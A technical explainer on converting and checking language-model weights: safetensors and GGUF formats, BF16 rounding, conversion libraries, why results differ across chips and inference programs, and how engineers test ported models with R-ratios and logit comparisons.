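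The rules make these files easy to check. Tensors can't overlap, the data can't contain gaps, no name may appear twice, and the official library rejects headers above 100 megabytes. The library's source code on docs.rs also includes an error for a tensor whose shape, type and offsets disagree. The library doesn't check tensor values, so a file full of infinities is valid.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for a program to run. The loader reads the header as text and copies bytes to memory. PyTorch's older files use pickle, Python's general way of saving objects. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include calls to any Python function, so loading a malicious file runs the attacker's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default allows only a short list of functions when it loads a file, which reduces the danger, but the loader still interprets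 instructions. The safetensors library is also small enough to audit. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for the library behind HDF5, an older scientific format.

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Like safetensors, it lists each tensor's name, shape, type and offset before the raw data. It also includes the model's settings and vocabulary, so one file is enough to run the model. GGUF files usually contain quantized weights, which take up eight bits or fewer each. In one common type, each weight takes up four bits and each block of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight.

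A safetensors file contains no code, but other files in its folder might. The folder usually includes a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. According to NVIDIA's *Get Started with Hugging Face Conversion*, some models also need custom Python code. A pipeline meant to release only data has to check every file in the folder.

### Rounding one weight by hand

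Take a weight of 0.1. FP32 stores the nearest value it can represent, in 32 bits:

- sign: 0
- exponent: 01111011
- fraction: 10011001100110011001101

BF16 keeps only the first seven bits of the fraction, 1001100. The remaining 16 bits are 1100110011001101, or 52,429 in decimal. This is above the halfway point of 32,768, so the converter rounds up and the fraction becomes 1001101. The new weight is 0.10009765625. Cutting off the 16 bits would have given 0.099609375, which is further from 0.1. If the dropped bits are exactly at the halfway point, the usual rule picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0.

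Converting weights from FP32 to BF16 loses information because about 65,536 FP32 numbers round to each BF16 number. But each result depends only on the weight's 32 bits and the rounding rule. The converter doesn't add weights together, so the number of chips and the order of the work make no difference. A pipeline can therefore require converters written separately by two teams, in different languages and for different machines, to produce the same hash for every tensor.

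The teams first have to agree on how the rounding rule handles halfway cases and extremely small numbers, which some chips replace with zero. The rule should also reject NaN, the "not a number" value that invalid arithmetic produces, because programs may encode it in different ways. A reviewer can then test the rounding routine on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible FP32 inputs, which takes a single computer minutes.

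Hashes of whole files are less reliable for checking that weights match. The safetensors format allows different tensor orders, different text labels and extra spaces after the header, so two correct converters can produce different files with identical weights. To avoid false mismatches, the pipeline can either prescribe the exact header or hash each tensor separately.

The rounding also has less effect if the model multiplied in BF16 during training, because the model was already using these rounded weights. If the checkpoint includes them, the converter doesn't have to round anything.

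Some tensors should not be rounded, however. Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's conversion library, keeps FP32 for certain numbers that help the router choose experts in mixture-of-experts models, and for any other parameters that a model's code lists by name. Each tensor's specification therefore includes its required number type, along with its name and shape.

### Reversible and lossy steps

| Step | Can a program undo it exactly? | How to check it |
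|---|---|---|
| Drop the optimizer state | No, but the weights are untouched | Hash the weights before and after |
| Join or split shards | Yes | Round trip |
| Rename tensors | Yes | Round trip |
| Fuse or separate matrices | Yes | Round trip |
| Transpose or reorder rows | Yes | Round trip |
| Drop the second copy of a tied matrix | Yes, if the copies match | Compare the copies first |
| Add or subtract 1 in normalization weights | Not always | Second converter |
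| Cast FP32 to BF16 | No | Second converter |
| Quantize to 8 bits or fewer | No | Second converter, if the rule is fixed |

A round-trip test converts a model to the new format and back, then compares the result with the original. skills.sh's *Parity Testing for Megatron Bridge*, a copy of an NVIDIA test guide, makes this the first check on a new converter and requires a difference of exactly 0.0, because the conversion uses no floating-point arithmetic. Engineers run the test on one device first, then on several. A failure on one device points to the rules for renaming and rearranging weights, while a failure that appears only on several devices points to the code that splits and joins shards.

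Casting from FP32 to BF16 would make this round-trip test fail, so a pipeline should do all the rearranging in FP32, run the test, and cast last. After the cast, round trips between the two formats are exact, because converting BF16 to FP32 appends 16 zero bits and converting back removes them.

Converting normalization weights between formats can require arithmetic, which can lose information. These weights scale activations and are often close to 1. Some models store the scale itself, and others store its difference from 1. If a model stores a difference of 0.001 and the new format needs the full scale, the converter adds 1 to get 1.001, which BF16 rounds to 1.0. Converting back then gives 0 instead of 0.001. NVIDIA's *Adding New Model Support in Megatron-Bridge* accordingly requires an exact round trip for layout changes but tells engineers to investigate arithmetic changes separately.

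The way a test compares tensors also matters. The skills.sh guide includes a comparison function for engineers to copy into their scripts. The function subtracts one tensor from the other and reports a mismatch if the largest difference is above zero. If a faulty conversion filled a tensor with NaN, the largest difference would also be NaN, which isn't above zero, so the function would report a match. Comparing hashes would catch the error.

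### Conversion libraries

Older converters commonly loaded two complete copies of a model, one in each format, on a single GPU. Megatron Bridge works through a model that is already spread over many chips, one parameter at a time. To export a model, it does the following:

1. It lists all parameters on all chips and sorts them, so that every chip handles them in the same order.
2. It looks up each name in a registry. A pattern such as "decoder.layers.*.mlp.linear_fc2.weight" covers all layers at once.
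3. It collects the parameter's shards from the chips that hold them.
4. It applies the rule from the registry, for example to split a fused matrix into queries, keys and values.
5. It writes the result to a safetensors file or passes it straight to another program.

In a benchmark in the Megatron Bridge examples, importing a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model onto eight GPUs took 19 seconds and exporting it took 2.4 seconds, without writing any files. At that speed, developers can send fresh weights to an inference program during reinforcement learning. But because the export passes tensors straight to the calling program, a three-line Python script can receive every weight in full. A secure version would have to offer the same export without giving the caller the tensors.

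The rules for one model are short. The Qwen3 file is 108 lines long, mostly pairs of names, and a reviewer could read it in an afternoon. Unusual models need more rules. NVIDIA's guide describes special ones for how GLM stores its experts, how MiniMax-M2 normalizes queries and keys, and how some Nemotron-H layers are numbered. NVIDIA tells developers to keep such rules in the model's own folder and not to change the shared conversion code.

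Developers can write and test most of the conversion code without the real weights. NVIDIA's *Contribute a New Model to Megatron Bridge* asks for tests on a tiny model, which must load with no parameters missing and export tensors with the expected shapes and number types. The unit tests in NVIDIA's *Test and Example Patterns* use a mock configuration with four layers and need no weights. The documentation for MaxText, Google's training software for JAX, suggests saving a checkpoint of random numbers to see which names and shapes the converter has to produce.

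NeMo AutoModel, another NVIDIA library, avoids much of the conversion work by using Hugging Face's conventions during training. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.llama.state_dict_adapter*, its Llama code keeps the query, key, value, gate and up matrices separate, under their Hugging Face names. The adapter passes the tensors through unchanged and only has to handle tied embeddings. NVIDIA's *Hugging Face Transformers API Compatibility* says that the saved files load directly in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs. A developer who controls both the training and the inference software could do the same, leaving the fixed pipeline less to convert.

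SkillsMP's *parity-testing*, a copy of AutoModel's guide, describes a round-trip test that first checks that no tensor names are missing or added, then requires a difference of zero for every tensor. Engineers following the guide also confirm that tied embeddings still share one tensor after loading.

### Mistakes that load without an error

A converter can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose its author swaps the gate and up matrices in the registry. The two have the same shape, so the output file still has the expected names and shapes. The round trip also succeeds because converting back undoes the swap, as can happen with errors in resharding. But the model applies a nonlinear function only to the gate matrix's result, so the model's output would be badly wrong. Comparing the file with one from a separately written converter would probably expose the swap.

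A similar error can occur with square matrices. One routine in Megatron Bridge decides whether to transpose an expert's matrix by comparing its shape with the expected one. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.conversion.param_mapping* warns that this is ambiguous for a square matrix, which has the same shape when transposed. Developers have to specify the orientation.

NVIDIA's guide to adding models describes several other silent failures. One affects checkpoints with quantized weights, which are stored as low-precision numbers with separate scales. Megatron Bridge recognizes one 8-bit format and applies its scales automatically, but doesn't do this for other formats. The guide warns that loading the raw numbers without scaling them gives a "silently broken model" whose predictions are no better than chance. It suggests checking the weights' standard deviation, which is typically about 13 before scaling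 and 0.006 after. Even the recognized format can go wrong if a developer adds code that assumes one scale for every block of 128 × 128 weights when the checkpoint uses another block size.

Other failures come from the configuration file. Models that handle both images and text have one group of settings for the whole model and another for the language part. The setting for tied embeddings is in the first group, but a developer might look for it in the second. The code in NVIDIA's guide assumes that the embeddings aren't tied if it can't find the setting, so looking in the wrong place would give the model a separate output matrix with no weights from the checkpoint. One of Megatron's model types also has no position encoding unless the developer turns it on. If it were left off, the model would lose most of its information about word order even if every weight were correct.

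Hashing the weights can't reveal these errors, so a pipeline has to convert and compare the configuration as strictly as it does the weights. NVIDIA notes that Megatron-LM checkpoints normally lack the configuration file that Megatron Bridge needs for export, so engineers have to generate and validate one first. Saving that file with every checkpoint would remove this manual step.

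## Why does the same model give different numbers on different chips?

Computers round the result of most additions, so the total of a long list of numbers depends on the order in which a program adds them. Different chips and programs use different orders, and some also round differently. The same weights and text can therefore produce slightly different logits even when every file is correct, which limits how strict a parity test can be.

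### Rounding and the order of addition

BF16 has only eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose that a program adds 256, 1 and 1, and rounds to BF16 after each step:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. The first sum, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, so it rounds to 256, whose last bit is 0. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. The two small numbers make 2, and BF16 can represent 258 exactly.

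In ordinary arithmetic the grouping makes no difference, a property called associativity. Floating-point addition doesn't have it.

AI chips reduce the error by multiplying BF16 numbers but adding the products in FP32, which has 24 significant bits. The order of addition still affects the result, but by less. In FP32, for example, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

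Programs then usually round the total to BF16 before the next operation, and this can magnify a tiny difference. For example, FP32 totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 lie on either side of 1.00390625, the halfway point between two neighbouring BF16 numbers, so one becomes 1.0 and the other 1.0078125. The gap is now more than 30,000 times as wide, and the next layer uses the rounded values.

### What changes the order

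When a matrix with 16,384 columns multiplies a vector, each output is the sum of 16,384 products. A GPU routine, called a kernel, cuts this work into tiles and adds up one tile at a time. Some kernels also split each sum among several processors on the chip and combine the partial totals at the end. Changing the tile size or the split changes the order in which the products are added.

Nvidia's matrix library contains many kernels and picks one based on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Other software times several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search on three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on one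 chip changed the chosen configuration for one shape in nine, because the fastest candidates were nearly tied.

The hardware fixes part of the order in which numbers are added. Nvidia's GPUs do most matrix multiplication in special circuits called tensor cores. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), an A100 tensor core adds eight products to a running total at once, lining them all up with the largest and cutting off any bits that fall outside a 26-bit window. Other chip generations group the products and cut bits differently.

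In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same matrices on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210 and compared 15,552 outputs. The results differed for 14,738 outputs when each chip used its own company's library, and for 15,211 when both used a kernel that processed the tiles in the same order. All 15,552 matched when both chips added the products one by one with ordinary arithmetic, so the mismatch arose inside the matrix circuits, where standard software settings have no effect.

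Fusing operations changes how many times a result is rounded. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If a and b are both 1.0078125, their exact product is about 1.015686. Separate BF16 instructions round this to 1.015625, so subtracting 1.015625 leaves 0, while a fused instruction leaves about 0.00006. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, often decides whether to fuse operations without the programmer's involvement. Chips also approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables, which vary between generations.

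Batch size matters because servers process several users' requests together, and a larger batch changes the shapes of the matrices, so the software may switch kernels. *Detent* (2026) lists several such switches: a common attention kernel sets its tile width and number of splits from the batch, and the method for combining results from several chips depends on the amount of data. In *BlockLock* (2026), Qi, Reviriego and colleagues kept one request the same and changed only the requests that shared its batch. With ordinary batching, only 52.59% of the comparisons gave identical output. Cankaya found that the words in the other requests made no difference, which suggests that the shapes are the cause.

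Changing the number of chips can change a model's output when each chip computes part of the same sum. This can happen under tensor parallelism, where going from two chips to four regroups the additions. Pipeline parallelism only passes finished activations from chip to chip, and Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four A100s arranged this way. Regrouping has a larger effect at lower precision. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs instead of two, and 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16.

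All of these effects are repeatable, because the same software on the same chip with the same batch adds numbers in the same order. With atomic addition, however, the order can vary from run to run, because each processor adds its partial total to a shared result as soon as it finishes. Cankaya found atomic addition only in certain kernels for models with integer-quantized weights, and concluded that inference is otherwise deterministic. But Qi and colleagues got varying results from Nvidia's default attention routine on an H100, with a single request in the batch, and the variation stopped when they turned the routine off. Engineers therefore have to check that their software gives the same results on repeated runs before comparing it with anything else.

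### Which chips agree

Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on each of seven Nvidia GPUs, with the same 1,134-token prompt, and compared the activations. The ten runs on each GPU matched exactly. The table gives the distance between the results from different GPUs, where 0 means that every bit matched:

| | A100 (two versions) | A40 | H100 (two versions) and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
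| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | | | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | | | | 0 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same tensor cores, which would explain why their numbers match. The A40 and A100 give different numbers even though Nvidia sells both as part of its Ampere generation, so a shared generation name does not guarantee a match.

Software versions can matter as much as the chip. Activations shifted by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

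Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every bit of an A100's full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. It also matched other chips on single blocks of the model, except for one operation on the H100 with a 100-token input, where Nvidia's library used a proprietary kernel. A bit-exact reference therefore doesn't always require the original chip, but someone has to work out how every kernel involved behaves.

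### How one token changes the rest of an answer

Small differences in logits often have no visible effect. In greedy decoding, where a program always picks the token with the highest logit, they change the choice only when the top two logits are very close. Qi and colleagues found such a case at the 280th token of an answer. One logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, a difference of a single BF16 step at that size, and another token then had the highest logit.

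The model then reads its own output to produce the next token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that match until one gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other puts "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that, the runs continue from different text, so even perfect arithmetic would not make them match again.

Cooper and colleagues found that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other for about 1% of 2.6 million tokens. Changing the GPU typically moved the gap between them by 0.063 in BF16, which is enough to change which token ranks first in many of these cases. If each token has a probability p of changing, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. The formula's predictions were typically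 about 1.5 times the measured rates.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they are especially sensitive to small numerical differences. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The two ordinary models varied by less than 2 points in BF16. With so few problems, each answer that changes from right to wrong lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, so the 9.15-point figure partly reflects the small test.

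Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison on three GPU types with three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. They also found a source of divergence unrelated to arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on either side of midnight had different inputs. In one comparison, this alone made 37.6% of the problems diverge.

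### Differences between inference programs

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the chip fixed and changed the software. They ran five models on one H100 with five inference programs, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts and decoding settings the same and ran one request at a time. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a reasoning model scored 78.47% with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama, a program for running models locally.

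Most of this gap came from hidden settings. Ollama added an extra start token to the prompt and penalized repeated words by default. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. Pape and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so the gains can't simply be added together. Engineers can fix these set-up errors by comparing the exact input tokens and settings.

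Numerical differences remained after such fixes. Several programs store their work on the start of a prompt for reuse, so they process the prompt in pieces and add numbers in a different order. Turning this off in Ollama changed one model's score on GPQA, a science test, by 3.54 points, or seven of 198 questions. Pape and colleagues compared the activations at every layer and found small differences that built up across layers, with no single layer at fault. So when two programs give different results, the size of the final gap doesn't show whether the cause is a wrong setting or ordinary rounding.

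### Why scores can still agree

The same model can produce different tokens on two GPUs without changing the conclusions of an evaluation. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which share an architecture. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, even though the server used a batch-invariant mode, which is meant to keep batch size from affecting the results. But all nine statistical conclusions they compared were the same on both GPUs, and no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. Xu and Chen didn't trace the cause of the token differences. In a later study with two other models on a single RTX 5090, all 800 repeated calls per model matched token for token.

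Results for code are similar. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with a smaller range but three more bits of precision. With the two formats, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical programs for only 26.2% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, but the programs both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6% of the tasks.

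Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. On GSM8K, 19% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong when the format changed. The total score would barely move if about as many answers became right as became wrong. So neither similar scores nor different text is strong evidence of whether two versions compute the same thing.

Comparing logits can reveal differences that comparing answers misses. Fuadi and colleagues found that only 9.26% of an 8-billion-parameter model's logits were identical on the A100 and the MI210, yet 93.5% of its answers matched word for word. The answers averaged only 12.5 tokens, which left little chance for a token to change. Computing in FP32 on the MI210 took 3.15 times as long and hardly changed accuracy. It reduced the squared error in the logits by 43%, but a test that counted only exact matches would have missed most of that improvement, because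 the share of identical logits rose only to 11.24%.

Raising the precision of only one version doesn't always bring two versions closer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the error in the logits rose by 10.7% when the AMD chip used FP32 and the reference stayed in BF16. The router also chose different experts more often. The BF16 reference has its own rounding errors, which a more accurate version doesn't reproduce.

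### Repeatable results on one type of chip

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Estimates of how much they slow computation vary widely. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for the kernels the company Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, while Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 1.6 to 2.1 times for the same kernels. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says its version for DeepSeek-V4 adds very little overhead.

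Another approach is to keep the shapes constant so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed size. Qi and colleagues built a similar system that processed prompts one at a time, which took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their own method keeps prompts together but gives each a row of fixed width. It took 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary PyTorch batching and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The guarantee holds only for one batch size, one type of chip and one set of software, but a parity test can easily keep all of these fixed.

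### What parity can mean

How closely two results can match depends on what changed between the runs:

| What changed | What a parity test can require |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the physical card | Identical bits, if no routine uses atomic addition |
| H100 to H200, with the same software | Identical bits in Cankaya's tests |
| Number of pipeline stages | Identical bits in Cankaya's test |
| Batch size or tensor-parallel split | A tolerance, or identical bits with special kernels |
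| Kernel library or inference program | Usually a tolerance |
| Chip generation or manufacturer | A tolerance, or identical bits with special arithmetic |
| Number format | A tolerance |

If a checkpoint has only been resharded, engineers can load the old and new versions into the same layout on the same chips and require identical logits. Format conversion usually ends in a different inference program, so the logits may differ even if every weight is correct. A port to another company's chip changes both the hardware and the kernels, and engineers have to decide how large a difference in the logits to accept.

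Different chips can produce bit-identical results. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that read BF16 weights, convert them to FP32 and add in an order that depends only on the matrix shapes. The kernels avoid tensor cores and use standard arithmetic instructions that give the same bits on every chip. The matrix multiplications gave identical outputs on the A100, L40S and H100, and the generated text differed on one problem in one of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. That difference came from attention, which still used the ordinary kernels. The method is 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, an earlier FP32 method by Yuan and colleagues that makes changes in the output text rare but doesn't fix the order of addition. However, avoiding tensor cores gives up much of a modern AI chip's speed.

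Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, and the results stayed identical over 200 steps. MXFP4 numbers have so few bits that an FP32 total can often hold their sum exactly, and without rounding, the order of addition doesn't change the result. Their program checks whether each output is guaranteed to be exact and, if not, recomputes it with slower, exact arithmetic. On the AMD chip, each step took 11.8–60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training when inputs were large, and up to 77.3% longer when they were small. BF16 numbers vary much more in size, so an FP32 total is less likely to hold their sum exactly. For comparison, Rhyner and colleagues cite OPEN-1B, a system that uses 8-bit integers and BF16 to replay training on different hardware and took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as BF16 training.

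A parity test is short, so engineers could accept running it several times slower than normal service. Fuadi and colleagues' one-by-one additions gave exactly the same results on AMD and Nvidia chips, and a test that adds this way could check a port's matrix multiplications without any tolerance. But it would not cover the fast kernels that the port will use in service, which would still need a test with a tolerance.

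## How do engineers test that a model ported to a new chip is correct?

A parity test with a tolerance has to distinguish bugs from ordinary rounding. Engineers usually run the trusted reference at the port's precision, measure its error, and require the port's error to be about as small. They test small parts of the model first, then the whole model's logits, and finally its benchmark scores.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, has a guide to checking models ported to Trainium, its own AI chip. The guide, *Deep dive*, updated in August 2026, describes eight stages for comparing a port with the Hugging Face version of the same model. An AI agent directs the work but has to run AWS's scripts without changing them. The agent or an engineer writes only the list of matching parts, the tests for individual parts, and any fixes.

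| Stage | What happens | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Match the parts of the two versions | Ordinary processor |
| 1 | Smoke test: generate some short text | Trainium |
| 2 | Test each part separately | Ordinary processor |
| 3 | Locate the fault | Ordinary processor |
| 4 | Patch the faulty part | Ordinary processor |
| 5 | Compare the logits of the whole model | Trainium |
| 6 | Compare the probabilities | Trainium, in the same run as stage 5 |
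| 7 | Compare benchmark scores | Trainium |

A model's code consists of nested modules, such as a layer, the attention block inside it, and the matrices inside that. In stage 0, a script lists the modules of the reference and the port, and someone matches them up. Some differences are normal. For example, the port may combine the query, key and value matrices, or split a matrix so that several chips can share it. But a missing normalization module is a bug, and so is having 47 layers when the reference has 48.

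Another script looks for modules, such as normalization, that can use different code on an ordinary processor than on Trainium. Engineers have to test both versions, because a test on the ordinary processor never runs the code that Trainium will use.

The smoke test in stage 1 runs the port and the reference model on the same ten prompts and compares the next 32 tokens under greedy decoding. The port passes if more than 30% of the tokens match. The threshold is low because a single near tie between two candidate tokens can change the rest of an answer, and the test only checks that the port produces coherent text. A port that fails still goes on to stage 2, where engineers look for the cause.

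### The R-ratio

In stage 2, the agent tests the modules one at a time, from simple ones such as normalization up to a complete layer. Each test fills a module with random weights and runs the same input three times: through the reference in FP32, through the reference in BF16, and through the port in BF16. The FP32 result serves as the right answer. The test then computes the R-ratio:

R = ‖port in BF16 − reference in FP32‖ / ‖reference in BF16 − reference in FP32‖

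The bars stand for the size of a difference, calculated by squaring every number in it, adding the squares, and taking the square root. AWS also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a module outputs two numbers. In BF16 the reference is off by 0.024 and 0.032, so its error is √(0.024² + 0.032²) = 0.040. If the port is off by 0.0264 and 0.0352, its error is 0.044 and R = 0.044 / 0.040 = 1.1, which passes AWS's default threshold of 1.2. If the port is off by 0.06 and 0.08, its error is 0.10 and R = 0.10 / 0.040 = 2.5, which suggests a bug.

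| R | AWS's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | The port is more precise than the reference, probably because of an extra conversion to FP32 |
| About 1.0 | No bug |
| Up to 1.2 | Acceptable differences in kernels or in the order of addition |
| 1.2 to 3 | Possible bug, such as a missing multiplier or a variance computed in BF16 instead of FP32 |
| 3 to 10 | Likely bug |
| Far above 10 | Wrong formula or a missing step, such as an adjustment to the position encoding |
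| Far above 100 | Completely wrong computation |

Because the reference's rounding error is in the denominator, the same threshold works for a single matrix and for a whole layer, where more rounding error builds up. But a bug can pass if the error it causes is small compared with the rounding error. When the two errors are unrelated, their squares add. A port with a rounding error of 0.040 and a bug error of 0.026 therefore has a total error of √(0.040² + 0.026²) = 0.048, and R is just under 1.2.

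The ratio also fails for the embedding table when the weights are already in BF16. Looking up a row involves no rounding, so the denominator is zero. Engineers can require an exact match instead. If the reference can't run in FP32, AWS changes the input by about one rounding step and uses the resulting change in the output as the baseline.

For ports to its version of vLLM, AWS compares the errors in more detail. The test collects the individual errors of the port and of the BF16 reference, both measured against FP32. The σ-ratio divides the typical size of the port's errors by the typical size of the reference's, much as R does. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) measures how far the two distributions overlap:

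BC = Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the reference's errors that fall into range i, and qᵢ is the same share for the port. Suppose 20% of the reference's errors are clearly negative, 60% are near zero and 20% are clearly positive. If the port's shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, BC is 0.995. If they are 0%, 50% and 50%, BC drops to 0.86, because the port's errors skew positive.

A module passes if BC is at least 0.99 or the σ-ratio is at most 1.0. In either case, its largest error must be less than five times the reference's, and its overall error less than three times the reference's. A port that is more precise than the reference passes under this rule, but under the R-ratio guide, engineers would have to explain the extra precision as a discrepancy.

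Attention is harder to test separately in vLLM because it needs the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. AWS has engineers test the matrices before and after the attention calculation, then test the calculation itself as part of the whole model.

### Finding the faulty part

In stage 3, a script goes through the ratios in order and looks for the point where they first rise. The numbers below are invented to show the two patterns it distinguishes:

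| Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Step | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

A spike, where the outputs differ at one layer but match again at the next, often comes from the comparison itself. For example, the test may have lined up the wrong rows of two tensors. If the output of layer 3 were badly wrong, layer 4 would be unlikely to match, because it works on that output. A lasting step, where the difference rises and stays high, suggests a real bug whose error passes to everything after it. AWS treats the start of the earliest step as the most likely source of the bug.

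This is only a rule of thumb, because correct layers can also shrink an error. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a training program split over several GPUs with a trusted single-GPU version. In one program with a faulty embedding module, the error was large in the first few layers and then faded. A script that looked only for lasting steps in the error could dismiss such a bug as a spike.

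When an error does spread, it can hide a second bug further along. TTrace therefore overwrites every module's input with the same values in both versions, so that each output depends only on that module's own code. AWS's *Accuracy* lists a comparable tool for inserting tensors into a compiled model, alongside tools for capturing and comparing them.

In stage 4, the agent fixes the faults by writing separate patches that replace the faulty functions before the model loads. It never edits the port itself. Common causes include a setting that the port doesn't read and a multiplication that comes after the rounding to BF16 instead of before it. The agent repeats the tests after each patch until every ratio is below 1.2. A patch that repairs one module but makes a larger block fail is incomplete.

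### Comparing logits

Stages 5 and 6 run the complete port on Trainium with the real weights. The test uses teacher forcing, which means all three versions continue from each token generated by the FP32 reference, even where their own output would differ. If each version continued from its own text, the first near tie between tokens could make the texts diverge, and comparing their later logits would be meaningless. In the earlier example, where one run ranked "know" highest and the other "have", both would continue from the same word and the test would count one disagreement.

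Engineers have several ways to compare the reference's logits, a, with the port's, b, over a vocabulary of N tokens:

- *Mean absolute error* is the average gap: (1/N) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
- *Cosine similarity* shows whether the two lists point in the same direction: Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 for a perfect match.
- *KL divergence* compares probabilities: Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). The reference's probabilities are pᵢ = e^aᵢ / Σ e^aⱼ, and qᵢ comes from b in the same way. It is 0 for a perfect match.
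- *Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which both versions give the same token the highest logit.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens for which the reference's logits are 3, 2 and 0. Here is how the measures respond to three different ports:

| Port's logits | Mean absolute error | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9, 2.1, 0 (small errors) | 0.067 | 0.9992 | 0.0039 | Yes |
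| 6, 4, 0 (everything doubled) | 1.67 | 1 | 0.145 | Yes |
| 13, 12, 10 (10 added to each) | 10 | 0.86 | 0 | Yes |

Doubling every logit is a serious fault because it makes the model's predictions far too confident, but it leaves cosine similarity unchanged. Adding 10 to every logit is harmless because the probabilities stay the same, yet it makes both the mean absolute error and the cosine similarity much worse. KL divergence distinguishes the two cases, since it is positive for the doubling and zero for the shift. Top-1 agreement doesn't detect the doubling because it changes only when a different token ranks first.

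Other developers also publish limits for these measures. Modular's *Logit comparison* covers MAX, the company's software for running models, and Huawei's *Logits Collection and Comparison* covers Huawei's Ascend chips. MaxText's *Checkpoint Conversion Utilities* includes a command that compares a converted checkpoint with the Hugging Face version.

| Developer | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Other limits |
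|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, stages 5 and 6 | At least 0.95 at 95% of positions | Limit calibrated on ports known to be good, at 95% of positions | R below 1.2 at 95% of positions; top-1 agreement above 50% |
| Modular | At least 0.999 | At most 0.01 at the worst position | |
| Huawei | Above 0.999 | Below 0.005 in BF16 or 0.0001 in FP16 | |
| MaxText | | At most 0.015 at the worst position | By default, one function lets 5% of predicted tokens differ |

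Huawei's FP16 limit is 50 times as strict as its BF16 limit, which is close to the ratio expected from rounding error. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so FP16's KL divergence should be about 64 times smaller.

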